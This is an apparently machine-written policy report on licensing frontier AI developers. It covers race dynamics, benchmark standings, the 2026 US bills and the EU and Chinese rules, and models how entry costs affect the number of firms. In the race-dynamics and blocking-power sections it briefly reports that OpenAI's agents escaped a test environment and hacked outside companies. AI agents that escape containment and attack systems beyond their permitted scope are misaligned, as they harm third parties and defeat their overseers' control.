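# Licensing Frontier AI Developers: Fewer Labs, Barriers to Entry and the Race to AGI

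## The argument and the terms it uses

Licensing frontier AI developers means making it unlawful to build the most capable AI systems without a government's permission. The government grants permission in advance, attaches conditions to it and can withdraw it. Many countries already have similar requirements for running a nuclear power plant or opening a bank. The usual argument for licensing AI developers is that a regulator could refuse or stop a developer whose safety work falls short. A second argument, which people spell out less often, is that permission would be hard to get, so fewer companies would have it, and a smaller group might hurry less and find it easier to agree on limits. Policymakers weighing both arguments have to ask whether development would be safer if the law required permission and fewer firms obtained it.

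*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose" for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, which excludes, say, a program that only reads X-rays. The frontier is relative, so a system can drop out of it because somebody trains a better one. A *frontier developer*, or lab, is an organisation that trains such systems, as distinct from the far larger number of companies that build products on top of them. *AGI*, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Many people who talk about an AI race mean a race to build AGI.

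### How two firms end up racing

In a simple example, two companies, A and B, are each trying to build AGI. The first to build it wins a *prize* worth 100 units. The prize is the extra reward for leading or arriving first, on top of whatever a company earns from having the technology. Each company can go slowly, with full testing, or go fast. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning the prize, so each can expect 50 on average. If only one goes fast, it is certain to win. But speed raises the chance of an accident that hurts everybody, and each company that goes fast adds 20 to the expected losses of *both* companies.

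| | B goes slowly | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slowly** | A 50, B 50 | A −20, B 80 |
| **A goes fast** | A 80, B −20 | A 10, B 10 |

A is better off going fast whatever B does. If B goes slow, A gets 80 by going fast instead of 50, and if B goes fast, A gets 10 instead of −20. The same is true for B, so both go fast and get 10 each, though both would prefer the 50 they would get if both went slow.

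In general terms, let *P* be the prize and *h* the loss that one company's speed inflicts on each of the two. A company that switches from slow to fast gains *P*/2 and loses *h*, whichever pace its rival has chosen, so it goes fast whenever *P*/2 is larger than *h*. When both go fast, each loses 2*h* compared with the outcome in which both go slow. Half of that loss comes from the rival and is the *hazard externality*, a risk that one developer creates and another party bears. If the prize were only 30, both companies would go slow, because *P*/2 would be 15 and *h* is 20. The table also omits losses to anyone but the two companies. If an accident would harm the public as well, the pace that suits A and B could still be too fast for everyone else.

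*Race dynamics* is the general name for this pressure on each developer to go faster, or to spend less on safety, because rivals might get ahead. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, give the standard account in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). When one company cuts its safety work to gain speed, its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's gets worse, which gives the others a reason to cut too. The three researchers also noted that being first is not always an advantage. A later entrant can build on the leader's research, learn from its mistakes in the market and wait until the regulations are clearer, and if those advantages are large, companies have little reason to race. They doubted that a race needs an end point, because companies that merely want to stay ahead of one another year after year face the same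 temptation, although a leader with a long lead has less reason to trade safety for speed.

People inside the labs now describe their position in these terms. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", urging Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI development. (*Pacing* means deliberately developing capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up.) Signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta said that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. This is testimony, and a company has an obvious interest in claiming that its rivals leave it no choice. Axios also reported that OpenAI had paused its own model training after its agents escaped a test environment and hacked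 into at least two outside companies. So a lab can stop alone, at least temporarily and after a serious incident. The petitioners also asked for a framework that would slow every lab, not for fewer labs.

### Who is at the frontier in late 2026

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, lead frontier AI development. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported scores of 169 for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and 166 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that it scored a record 174. By 26 November, the newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, was reporting that Anthropic and OpenAI were tied at 174 and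 calling the frontier a two-horse race.

That seems too narrow. Souissi's *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus* (2026) reported that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led a different composite score, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, in early November, with 60 points to 59 for Claude Opus 5.5. Google also leads the Arena ranking, in which users compare anonymous answers and vote for the one they prefer. IT之家's weekly summary of those votes, *AI大模型周榜* (2026), listed Google's models in the first three places in late November and Meta's in fourth. Arena measures users' preferences more than models' ability, but it covers more developers than the other sources do.

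| Developer | Country | Recent model | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 on Epoch's index |
| OpenAI | US | GPT-6 Astra | 169 on Epoch's index; a score of 174 for the company by late November (Parekh) |
| Google | US | Gemini 4 Carbon | First on Arena; first on Artificial Analysis in early November |
| Meta | US | Muse Wonder | 4th on Arena |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3 | 22nd on Arena, the highest Chinese model |
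| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.8 Max | 26th on Arena |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | China | GLM-5.3 | 30th on Arena; best open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity score |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4 | About eight months behind the US leaders in April |
| Tencent | China | Hy4 | On Arena's separate lists for agents and web development |

The leading American firms are weeks apart. Published estimates of how far the Chinese firms trail them range from almost nothing to most of a year. Using data that stop around the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had been American and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind.

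Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead was gone. A week later, British and American government testers found that the model still trailed the best American ones at hacking. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. It never achieved the most serious kind of software exploit in 41 attempts, while the best American models did so 20 times on average.

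Some of the disagreement comes from whether the gap is measured in score or in time. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) described the gap in score between the top American and Chinese models as almost completely closed, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent. On Arena, Kimi K3 is 39 points below the leader, which on the usual formula for these ratings means that voters would still prefer Kimi's answer about 44 times in 100. But a small difference in score can take months to make up. Epoch AI found in May that the best *open-weight* models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, had lagged the closed frontier by eight points on its index since January. That is only about 5 percent of a leading model's score, but it amounted to a lag of four months.

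In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), reporting jointly with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote that a safe six-month lead no longer exists in critical areas, especially cybersecurity. Its main example was an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest model could build complete exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which had been judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Mantell and Stewart put Zhipu's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cybersecurity. The two estimates are close, but the committees rejected the idea that half a year is a comfortable margin. The gap may also widen. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gave a figure of up to nine months and pointed to export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on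 another's outputs. By Bogaart and colleagues' count, the United States has received 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10 per cent. Roughly half a year is a fair working figure for released models, but nobody outside the labs can say much about unreleased ones.

### Four premises

The case for licensing as a way to have fewer developers needs four things to be true.

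1. A licence lowers the number of frontier developers.
2. Fewer developers race less and coordinate better.
3. Developers outside the licence do not undo the gain.
4. The gain exceeds the cost of concentration.

The argument works only if all four premises are true, which is less likely than any one of them being true. If each premise has an 80 per cent chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is about 41 per cent.

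A licence is a *barrier to entry*, a cost or legal obstacle that a new developer must overcome before it can compete, so the first premise seems almost true by definition. But the need for money and chips already keeps nearly everyone out. If all four American companies in the table obtained licences, and no fifth was about to join them, the number of leading developers would not change. Much also depends on the wording of the law, because bills loosely described as licensing differ on whether they require permission at all.

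The second premise combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that each company has less reason to rush when it has fewer rivals. The second is that a few companies can make and keep an agreement that many could not. The race in the table above needed only two firms, so going from four developers to two would not by itself move anyone out of the table's bottom right-hand corner. It might ease the pressure to race, and economists' formal models of races are relevant to when it would.

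The third depends on how far ahead the licensed labs are and how much the licence slows them. Suppose the licensed American labs are seven months ahead of Chinese labs and the licence delays them by a year. The Chinese labs would end up five months ahead if they kept their pace, though they might not, since some of their progress seems to depend on American models. Licensed labs with an unlicensed rival close behind also have a reason to keep racing, even if they are friendly with one another. Askell and colleagues warned in 2019 that AI companies can move fairly easily, so national rules may lead countries to compete by offering laxer ones.

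The fourth is the hardest to settle because it requires weighing a lower chance of catastrophe against a few *incumbents* (the developers already at the frontier when licensing begins) gaining more power and probably charging higher prices. These have no common unit, so even people who agree on every fact could weigh them differently.

### Where the proposal came from

Licensing became a prominent proposal in AI policy on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. He proposed a new agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could withdraw the licence from a company that broke safety standards. Under his proposal, small companies and open-source projects below that level would not need a licence.

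Critics objected at once that the chief executive of OpenAI, the best-known AI company in the world, was inviting the government to decide who could compete with it. Clément Delangue, the head of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, compared requiring a licence to train models to requiring one to write code, and said it would concentrate power further. The suspected problem is called *regulatory capture*, which means regulation that comes to serve the firms it is supposed to restrain.

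Altman based his case for licensing on what a company would have to do to get and keep a licence, while the critics focused on how many companies would be left. Neither side claimed that having fewer companies would itself improve safety, which is the second premise.

### The conditions and the number

A licence could make AI development safer in two ways, which the debate often fails to distinguish. The *conditions effect* comes from the obligations on each licence holder, such as testing its models, securing them against theft and perhaps keeping to a limit on speed. The *number effect* comes from having fewer firms, regardless of their obligations.

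The two-firm example separates the two effects. Suppose the licence forbids going fast and both companies get one. Each now expects 50, and the improvement is due entirely to the condition because the number of companies hasn't changed. But each could still gain 30 by cheating, so the regulator has to be able to catch cheats. Now suppose only A gets a licence, and it contains no safety conditions. A expects 100 if it goes slowly and 80 if it goes fast, so it goes slowly without being required to. This is the number effect. It seems easier to police, but it disappears if an unlicensed company C starts up abroad, because A then faces the payoffs in the original table again.

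Askell and colleagues give a reason to take the conditions effect seriously on its own. They ask why drug companies, which also profit from reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and customers have raised the minimum standard of safety to a level that most people accept, which does not depend on there being few drug companies. They also note that a company able to shut out all future competitors would probably face less market pressure to develop responsibly, though still some. The number effect may therefore partly offset its own benefit, since a lone developer has less reason to hurry but also less reason to meet other people's expectations.

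Real licences would both impose conditions and reduce the number of firms, because demanding conditions cost money and some companies would drop out rather than pay. The policy choice still depends on which of these effects improves safety more. If it is mostly the conditions, a government could impose them on every developer and try to keep as many competitors as possible, for instance by helping small firms to comply. It makes sense to count the loss of firms as a gain only if having fewer of them makes the industry much safer in itself. The useful evidence on this comes from cases in which the number of firms changed but the rules did not, because when a regulator has also tightened the rules, the new rules could explain any improvement in safety.

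## Which rules count as a licence

The word "license" doesn't reliably show which bills would license AI developers. The bill that comes closest to doing so calls its permit a charter. Two of the main texts that members of Congress put forward in 2026 use "license" for auditors, and both would let developers train and sell models without prior approval.

### What happens if the regulator does nothing

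A licensing rule requires a developer to get permission before it acts. One way to tell whether a rule does this is to suppose that the regulator does nothing. The rule is a licence only if the developer would then have to wait, however heavy the fines for breaking it.

Suppose AI companies finish twelve frontier models in a year and a regulator has the staff to examine five. If companies need a licence to release a model, the other seven wait. If the regulator only has the power to block dangerous models, the other seven are released unexamined, even though the staff and the safety standard are the same. Such a shortage is likely because, as *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) pointed out, expertise in machine learning is concentrated in industry and universities, and the federal government lacks it.

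American drug law spent 24 years between these two positions. In 1937 a liquid medicine containing a poison used in antifreeze killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress required companies to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes approving AI models in a similar way, explains that the FDA had only 60 days to refuse. If it missed the deadline, the company could start selling. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress extended the period to 180 days and required the FDA to approve a drug before it could be sold. An AI law with a deadline like the one from 1938 would be a licence in name, but a developer could go ahead without approval if an overworked agency did not respond in time.

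### Rules that are easy to mistake for a licence

A developer registers by telling the government who it is and what it is building. Registration becomes a licence only if officials can refuse permission. Smith's definition doesn't separate the two. He describes a licensing system as one in which developers register with a government body, which then makes them follow certain practices. A company could do all of that without anyone deciding whether to let it proceed. His example is clearer because OpenAI has to apply for permission to train a model and again to deploy it.

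Disclosure duties require a developer to publish information such as its safety policy or test results. A company that honestly publishes alarming results has fully complied. Compulsory audits go further because an outsider checks the company's work, but the company can carry on during the audit, and a bad report leads to a fine or a lawsuit. If the law also requires a company to pass the audit before it trains or releases a model, the auditor is in effect issuing licences.

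Liability applies later still, when a court makes a developer pay for harm that has already happened. It gives every developer a reason to be careful but lets each one decide whether to proceed. Smith attributes some of the support for licensing to the worry that liability would come too late for severe harms.

A power to block a model is the hardest case to classify, because it can stop a developer as completely as refusing a licence can, but the government has to act first. Two House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment. The bill would let the Homeland Security Department order companies to take emergency action against AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*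 (2026). Developers could proceed until the department gave such an order.

Licensing also usually shifts the burden of proof to the applicant, who has to supply evidence that its system is safe. Without licensing, officials who want to block a system need evidence that it is dangerous. This matters for AI because tests are often inconclusive. Smith described the science of evaluating AI as in its infancy and noted that even leading developers discover new abilities in their models after release. When there is little evidence, a licensing authority can refuse a licence, but an authority that only has the power to block models may have to allow the release.

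### Permission for the developer, the training run or the release

Laws can require permission for different things, and this largely determines whether refusing permission removes a competitor or only delays a product.

A developer licence covers the whole organisation. If the government refuses or revokes it, the company has to leave frontier development, as company B did in the two-firm example when only A had a licence. It is the only kind of permission that lets the government remove a rival in a single decision.

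A training permit covers one training run, the months of computation that produce a new model. A company refused a permit can improve its security and reapply, or train a smaller model that needs no permit, so a single refusal only delays it. Repeated refusals would in effect exclude it. They would also hurt a newcomer more than an incumbent, because an incumbent can still sell and improve last year's model, while a newcomer may have nothing to sell.

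Of these, a release permit restricts entry the least. By the time the government decides, the company has already trained the model. If it is refused, it can fix the problem and apply again. Meanwhile, its own researchers can use the model to help build the next one, unless the law also forbids that. *Certified Safe* lists unapproved use inside the company first among the challenges its scheme would face. So a country could have strict release permits while its labs still race to AGI internally. Release permits also do nothing to prevent theft during training, or accidents during testing like the one at OpenAI.

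Smith adds that data centres could be licensed too. In his example, Microsoft would need a licence for the buildings that house its AI chips, and OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to deploy it. Only the owner of the chips needs a data-centre licence, but a lab that rents chips could be shut out if no licensed owner would take it as a customer. Smith also suggests that a government could require only a deployment licence but refuse it to any company that had trained its model carelessly. Companies would then have to follow the training rules from the start, even though no official had to approve the training run.

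### Proposals from 2023 to 2025

Four months after Altman's testimony, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for an AI law that included a licensing regime. Companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models (the senators' example was GPT-4) would register with an independent oversight body. To hold a licence, they would have to manage risks, test models before deployment and report incidents, and the body could audit applicants. The framework used the terms of both registration and licensing, as Smith's article later did, but a body that audits applicants can presumably reject some, which would make this a developer licence. The framework was an outline rather than a bill, and it set no threshold in computing power. It left enforcement to the oversight body and private lawsuits.

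The same two senators asked for less in their 2025 bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. According to the text on Congress.wiki, nobody may deploy an advanced system without complying with the bill's duties for developers, and violators face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Those duties amount to joining the programme and handing over information about the system. A company that did both could deploy whatever the tests found, so the bill requires developers to cooperate with the programme but not to get permission. The Senate referred the bill to committee on 29 September 2025, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*.

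*Certified Safe* contains the most detailed licensing scheme of the period. It is a policy proposal with no legal force, and it borrows the procedure by which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. A company planning to train a model above some large amount of computation, which the proposal leaves open, would go through these steps:

1. Before training, the company applies for a *training authorisation*. It submits the details of the model, a timetable and an estimate of how the model's abilities will grow, and the regulator verifies its safety and security measures.
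2. During training, which the regulator monitors, the two sides write a *certification basis*. The regulator lists the requirements for legal deployment, and the company plans experiments to show that the model meets each one.
3. After training, the company runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a *deployment card*, which sets out how the company may deploy the model and what it must keep doing to make it safe.

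If the regulator did not act, nothing could get past the first step, so this is plainly a licence. The permission is for models, though, and companies themselves would not have to qualify. The scheme also depends on the regulator knowing what to require. The FAA can draw on long experience with aircraft, and *Certified Safe* notes that American commercial aviation had seen two fatalities since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. Nobody has a comparable record for AI, and the main challenges the proposal lists include specifying requirements that would guarantee a model is ready and designing experiments to show that a model meets them.

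### The bills and drafts of 2026

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill it has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September, would go much further than the other 2026 texts. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on "advanced" AI. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that "advanced" means systems trained on 10²⁵ or more operations. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Any company building or selling advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. Companies would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment,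 according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

The bill therefore combines a developer licence with checks before development and before release. It would also be affected most by government inaction, because the pause would never end if the department never hired its staff. The pause would stop every American developer above the threshold, without limiting the number of companies. The government would choose who could continue only later, when it granted charters.

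Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a public summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, also lists a "corporate death penalty" for companies, which usually means forced dissolution. It defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which would cover AGI. Stan describes the definition in the bill itself as a system that *beats* human performance in most domains or tasks. Under that wording, a company might get a charter for a system that only equals people. The gap is probably narrow in practice, since a system that equals people at most things will beat them at many. But it determines whether reaching AGI would be illegal in the United States or would require a permit. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that the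 bill faced long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress.

The word "license" in the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June, could mislead readers because it applies to auditors rather than AI developers. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, would license private auditors called *independent verification organisations*, and could revoke the licence of any that lost its independence or used obsolete methods. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire one of these auditors and publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk, defined, ArcaMax reports, as death or injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in property damage. A developer would also publish a report on each new frontier model, but could do so on the day of release. These provisions are described in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section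 Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, and none of them requires a developer to wait for approval before releasing a model.

The penalty is a fine of up to $1 million a day, and federal or state attorneys general could ask a court for an injunction. A year of maximum fines would total $365 million, which is 73 per cent of revenue for a company just over the threshold but less than 1 per cent for a company with revenue of $50 billion. So the fines could drive out a small developer that broke the rules, while a large one might treat them as a cost of business, and only the injunction would reliably stop both.

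In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) with four colleagues. They had developed it as part of the Great American AI Act framework, according to Obernolte's office (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill keeps the licensed auditors and puts an under secretary of commerce in charge of them. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, calls it the most promising proposal to date, partly because the auditors would judge each developer's framework and Congress would not have to write technical standards into law.

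The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the figure in the Sanders bill, and sorts their developers by size. According to PolicyRisk, a "large" developer is one that took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI over the previous three years. A "very large" developer took in $5 billion and spent $10 billion, and only these companies would have to hire an auditor. Because a developer has to meet both figures, a start-up that spends billions but has almost no revenue would fall outside even the "large" tier. The under secretary could later raise the thresholds, which would exempt more companies. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day.

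BillTrack50's summary of the FRONTIER Act describes an emergency power that Trahan's summary of the June draft does not. The secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An order against development could temporarily take a company out of the race, which most blocking powers could not do. But the secretary would have to identify the danger first, and a developer that received no order could continue its work. LegiScan's *US HB9925* showed the bill still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September.

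Senators were meanwhile negotiating a bill of their own. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised a Reuters report on the talks between majority leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Their bill would create a duty of care requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had published no text by 14 September and were still discussing how much power the government would have. Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts to test their models. If a company had to wait for the experts to finish before releasing a model, the blocking power would become a release permit.

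Anthropic has also circulated a draft, which Politico published on 16 October. The Next Web, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), reported that evaluators would need no licence and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The model would presumably stay available until the judge decided, whereas under the Senate plan the government blocks the model first and the company has to go to court to free it. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said a passage that would override some state laws was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

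### Two rules already in force

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required all developers of general-purpose models to document their models and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict or withdraw a model. These rules are not a licence, because a developer that has notified the Commission does not have to wait for a reply before it trains the model or puts it on the market.

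China's rule is closer to a licence in practice, though it looks milder on paper. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. Officials test the service's answers, largely for political content, before they accept the filing, and they can order a company that breaks the rules to suspend its service. The company must wait until officials act, so the filing is in effect a release permit, though a company can train a model, use it internally and sell it abroad without one. The rule has not produced a small field either, as officials had accepted filings for more than 300 services by early 2025.

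### Whether anyone proposes a cap

Some governments limit the number of licences. New York City has capped its yellow-taxi medallions since 1937, so a driver who meets every requirement still needs somebody else's medallion. An AI law could similarly allow only, say, three frontier licences nationwide. Neither the sponsors' summaries of the 2026 bills nor the press reports on them mention such a cap, and the Blumenthal-Hawley framework had none. *Certified Safe* argues that approval would be practical partly because there are few models to regulate. Keeping the number small is not its aim, and it recommends research into keeping the regulatory burden low.

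Supporters of licensing tend to regard a smaller field as a danger. Smith warned that overly complex rules could "lock in the dominance of a handful of powerful companies". Sanders presented the ban as a way to stop "a handful of Big Tech CEOs" from writing their own rules. If licensing did leave fewer developers, this would be a side effect the sponsors of these proposals had not asked for. Even without a cap in the statute, a regulator could still limit the number of developers if the law let it choose among qualified applicants. The Sanders bill seems to leave the most room for this, because the new department would write the rules for its own charters.

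The table starts with the rules that could restrict entry most.

| Rule | Latest known stage | What needs permission | Who can stop a developer | How far it could restrict entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced September 2026 | The developer, its plans and the release | New Department of AI, before work begins | Could exclude a company outright; nobody could lawfully build superintelligence |
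| Blumenthal-Hawley framework | Outline from 2023 | The developer | Independent oversight body, through the licence | Could exclude a company outright |
| *Certified Safe* | Policy proposal from 2024 | The training run and the release | Regulator, before training and again before release | One refusal delays a model; repeated refusals exclude a company |
| China's filing rule | In force since 2023 | The public release, in practice | Cyberspace Administration, before launch | Can keep a service from the Chinese public, but not stop training |
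| FRONTIER Act | In a House committee, September 2026 | Nothing (auditors need licences) | Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order | Could suspend a company's development in an emergency |
| Senate draft | Unpublished, September 2026 | Nothing, unless testing must finish first | Government, by blocking a release | Could delay a product |
| EU AI Act | In force; model duties since 2025 | Nothing | European Commission, by order | Can take a model off the EU market |
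| Anthropic's draft | Under revision, October 2026 | Nothing | A court, at the government's request | Could delay or remove a product after a court case |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | In a Senate committee, September 2025 | Nothing, but developers must join federal testing | Department of Energy, if a developer refuses to take part | Little for a company that cooperates |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Nothing (auditors need licences) | A court, after a violation | Little, apart from the cost of complying |

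## How a licence reduces the number of developers

None of the 2026 bills appears to cap the number of licences, so licensing would reduce the number of developers only if officials refused some applications or some companies decided that frontier AI was no longer profitable. How many companies would leave depends on how much a licence costs them compared with what a frontier lab already spends.

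### Where the costs fall

Tests, documentation, lawyers and staff to deal with the regulator cost roughly the same whether a developer has a thousand customers or a hundred million. A bill of $20 million a year would be a fifth of revenue for a company that takes in $100 million and 0.2 per cent for one that takes in $10 billion, so the burden falls mostly on entrants. Developers already bear some of these costs because California, New York and Illinois have enacted rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A federal licence would add only the cost of any requirements that go beyond those rules.

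Delay costs the leaders money too. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew its Fable model and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of business customers, both in response to the Trump administration, according to *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* Dean Ball, who had worked on the administration's AI Action Plan, objected on 26 June (quoted in Willison, 2026). He argued that a lab recovers a significant part of a frontier model's training cost in the few months after release, before rivals catch up and margins shrink, so every week of delay shortens the time it has to make its money back. Ball had an interest in the matter, having announced that he was joining OpenAI, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. But his argument fits a market in which the leading firms are weeks apart.

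If a model earned its profit evenly over 26 weeks, a four-week wait would cost the lab about 15 per cent of that profit, assuming rivals didn't have to wait too. If the regulator held up every lab for four weeks, the model's profitable period would start and end four weeks later, because it ends when somebody releases a better model. The lab would lose some interest on its investment and any customers who went to a developer the licence didn't cover. Uneven delays do more damage, and a newcomer's first application would probably take longest because the officials wouldn't know the company. Incumbents can also keep selling other models while they wait. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were still closed to the public, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *The Once And Future Fable #5*.

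Investors dislike not knowing whether permission will come. On the seventh day of the June pause, the newsletter writer Zvi, who was following it more closely than most investors could, put the chance that it would end by 1 July at slightly under 50 per cent in *AI #173*. If a company has a one-in-five chance of being refused permission after it has spent the money, it needs a 25 per cent higher return when it succeeds to break even. Restrictions on customers also discourage investment. Ball argued that the data-centre boom rests on the assumption of a more or less global market, and that nobody builds a $100 billion data centre to serve only the 100 companies the government allows.

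Investor nervousness would hurt any company that depends on outside funding, including some incumbents. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites funding rounds of $110 billion for OpenAI and $30 billion for Anthropic, both in February 2026. Google, with annual revenue above $400 billion, can pay for training with money from its other businesses.

Official discretion could work for or against the established labs. *AI's new gatekeepers* (Li, 2026) described the American and Chinese governments as both wanting a say in when frontier models are released and who may use them. In June officials used that kind of power on two of the leading labs, and both stayed at the frontier. By the end of the month more than 100 American institutions had regained access to Anthropic's Mythos, while the public was still waiting for Fable. Over time, discretion seems more likely to favour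 companies that deal with officials every month and employ staff in Washington to talk to them.

Security requirements could be a bigger barrier to small firms than paperwork is. Protecting a model's parameters from a foreign intelligence service takes guarded buildings, vetted staff and isolated networks, and a lab needs these however few customers it has. A newcomer could rent space in a data centre that already met the standard, which would turn much of the fixed cost into rent, but it might have to rent from a company that backs a rival. Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon all own data centres, and Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, list Microsoft as an investor in OpenAI and the other two as investors in Anthropic.

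An explicit cap on licences would exclude only new companies if the existing labs got the first licences. A new company would then have to buy a licence holder or wait for one to lose its licence. If the government auctioned the licences instead, an existing lab could fail to get one.

### How many firms a prize can support

A standard economic model of a contest shows how a fixed cost changes the number of competitors. *N* identical firms compete for a prize *V*, and each pays a fixed cost *F* to take part. Each firm also chooses how much effort to spend, measured in the same units as the prize, and its chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Firms add effort until one more unit would raise their expected winnings by exactly one unit, which happens when each spends *V*(*N* − 1)/*N*². Subtracting this effort and the fixed cost from a firm's expected winnings of *V*/*N* leaves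 an expected profit of *V*/*N*² − *F*. Firms enter until one more would make that profit negative.

If the prize is 400 and the fixed cost is 16, five firms enter. Each has 400/25 = 16 left after paying for its effort, which just covers the fixed cost. With six firms, each would have only 400/36, or about 11, left and would make a loss.

| Firms | Effort per firm | Total effort | Left to each firm before fixed costs | Added licence cost at which this many remain |
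|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64 | 320 | 16 | None |
| 4 | 75 | 300 | 25 | Up to 9 |
| 3 | 88.9 | 266.7 | 44.4 | Above 9, up to 28.4 |
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 100 | Above 28.4, up to 84 |

A licence that costs 9 raises each firm's fixed cost from 16 to 25. All five firms would lose money if they stayed, so one leaves and the other four break even. To reduce the number to two, the licence would have to cost more than about 28.4, which is more than 1.7 times the original fixed cost.

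Total effort falls much more slowly than the number of firms. Going from five firms to four cuts it by only 6 per cent, and going from five to two cuts it by 37.5 per cent. Each remaining firm works harder, because with fewer rivals the same effort adds more to its chance of winning. A licence that removes a firm or two therefore helps slightly if the danger lies in the total amount of work going into AGI, but makes things worse if the danger lies in how hard the leading lab pushes. This changes when only one firm is left, because it can win with almost no effort.

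The example also suggests why established firms might welcome a small licence fee. The fifth firm was only just breaking even, so an added cost of 1 drives it out, and the other four then earn 8 each instead of nothing. A cap of two licences, with no added cost, would be worth 84 to each holder. In *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, Allyn (2026) reported that critics of a slowdown had a similar worry, that it could consolidate the leading labs' power just as others were trying to catch up.

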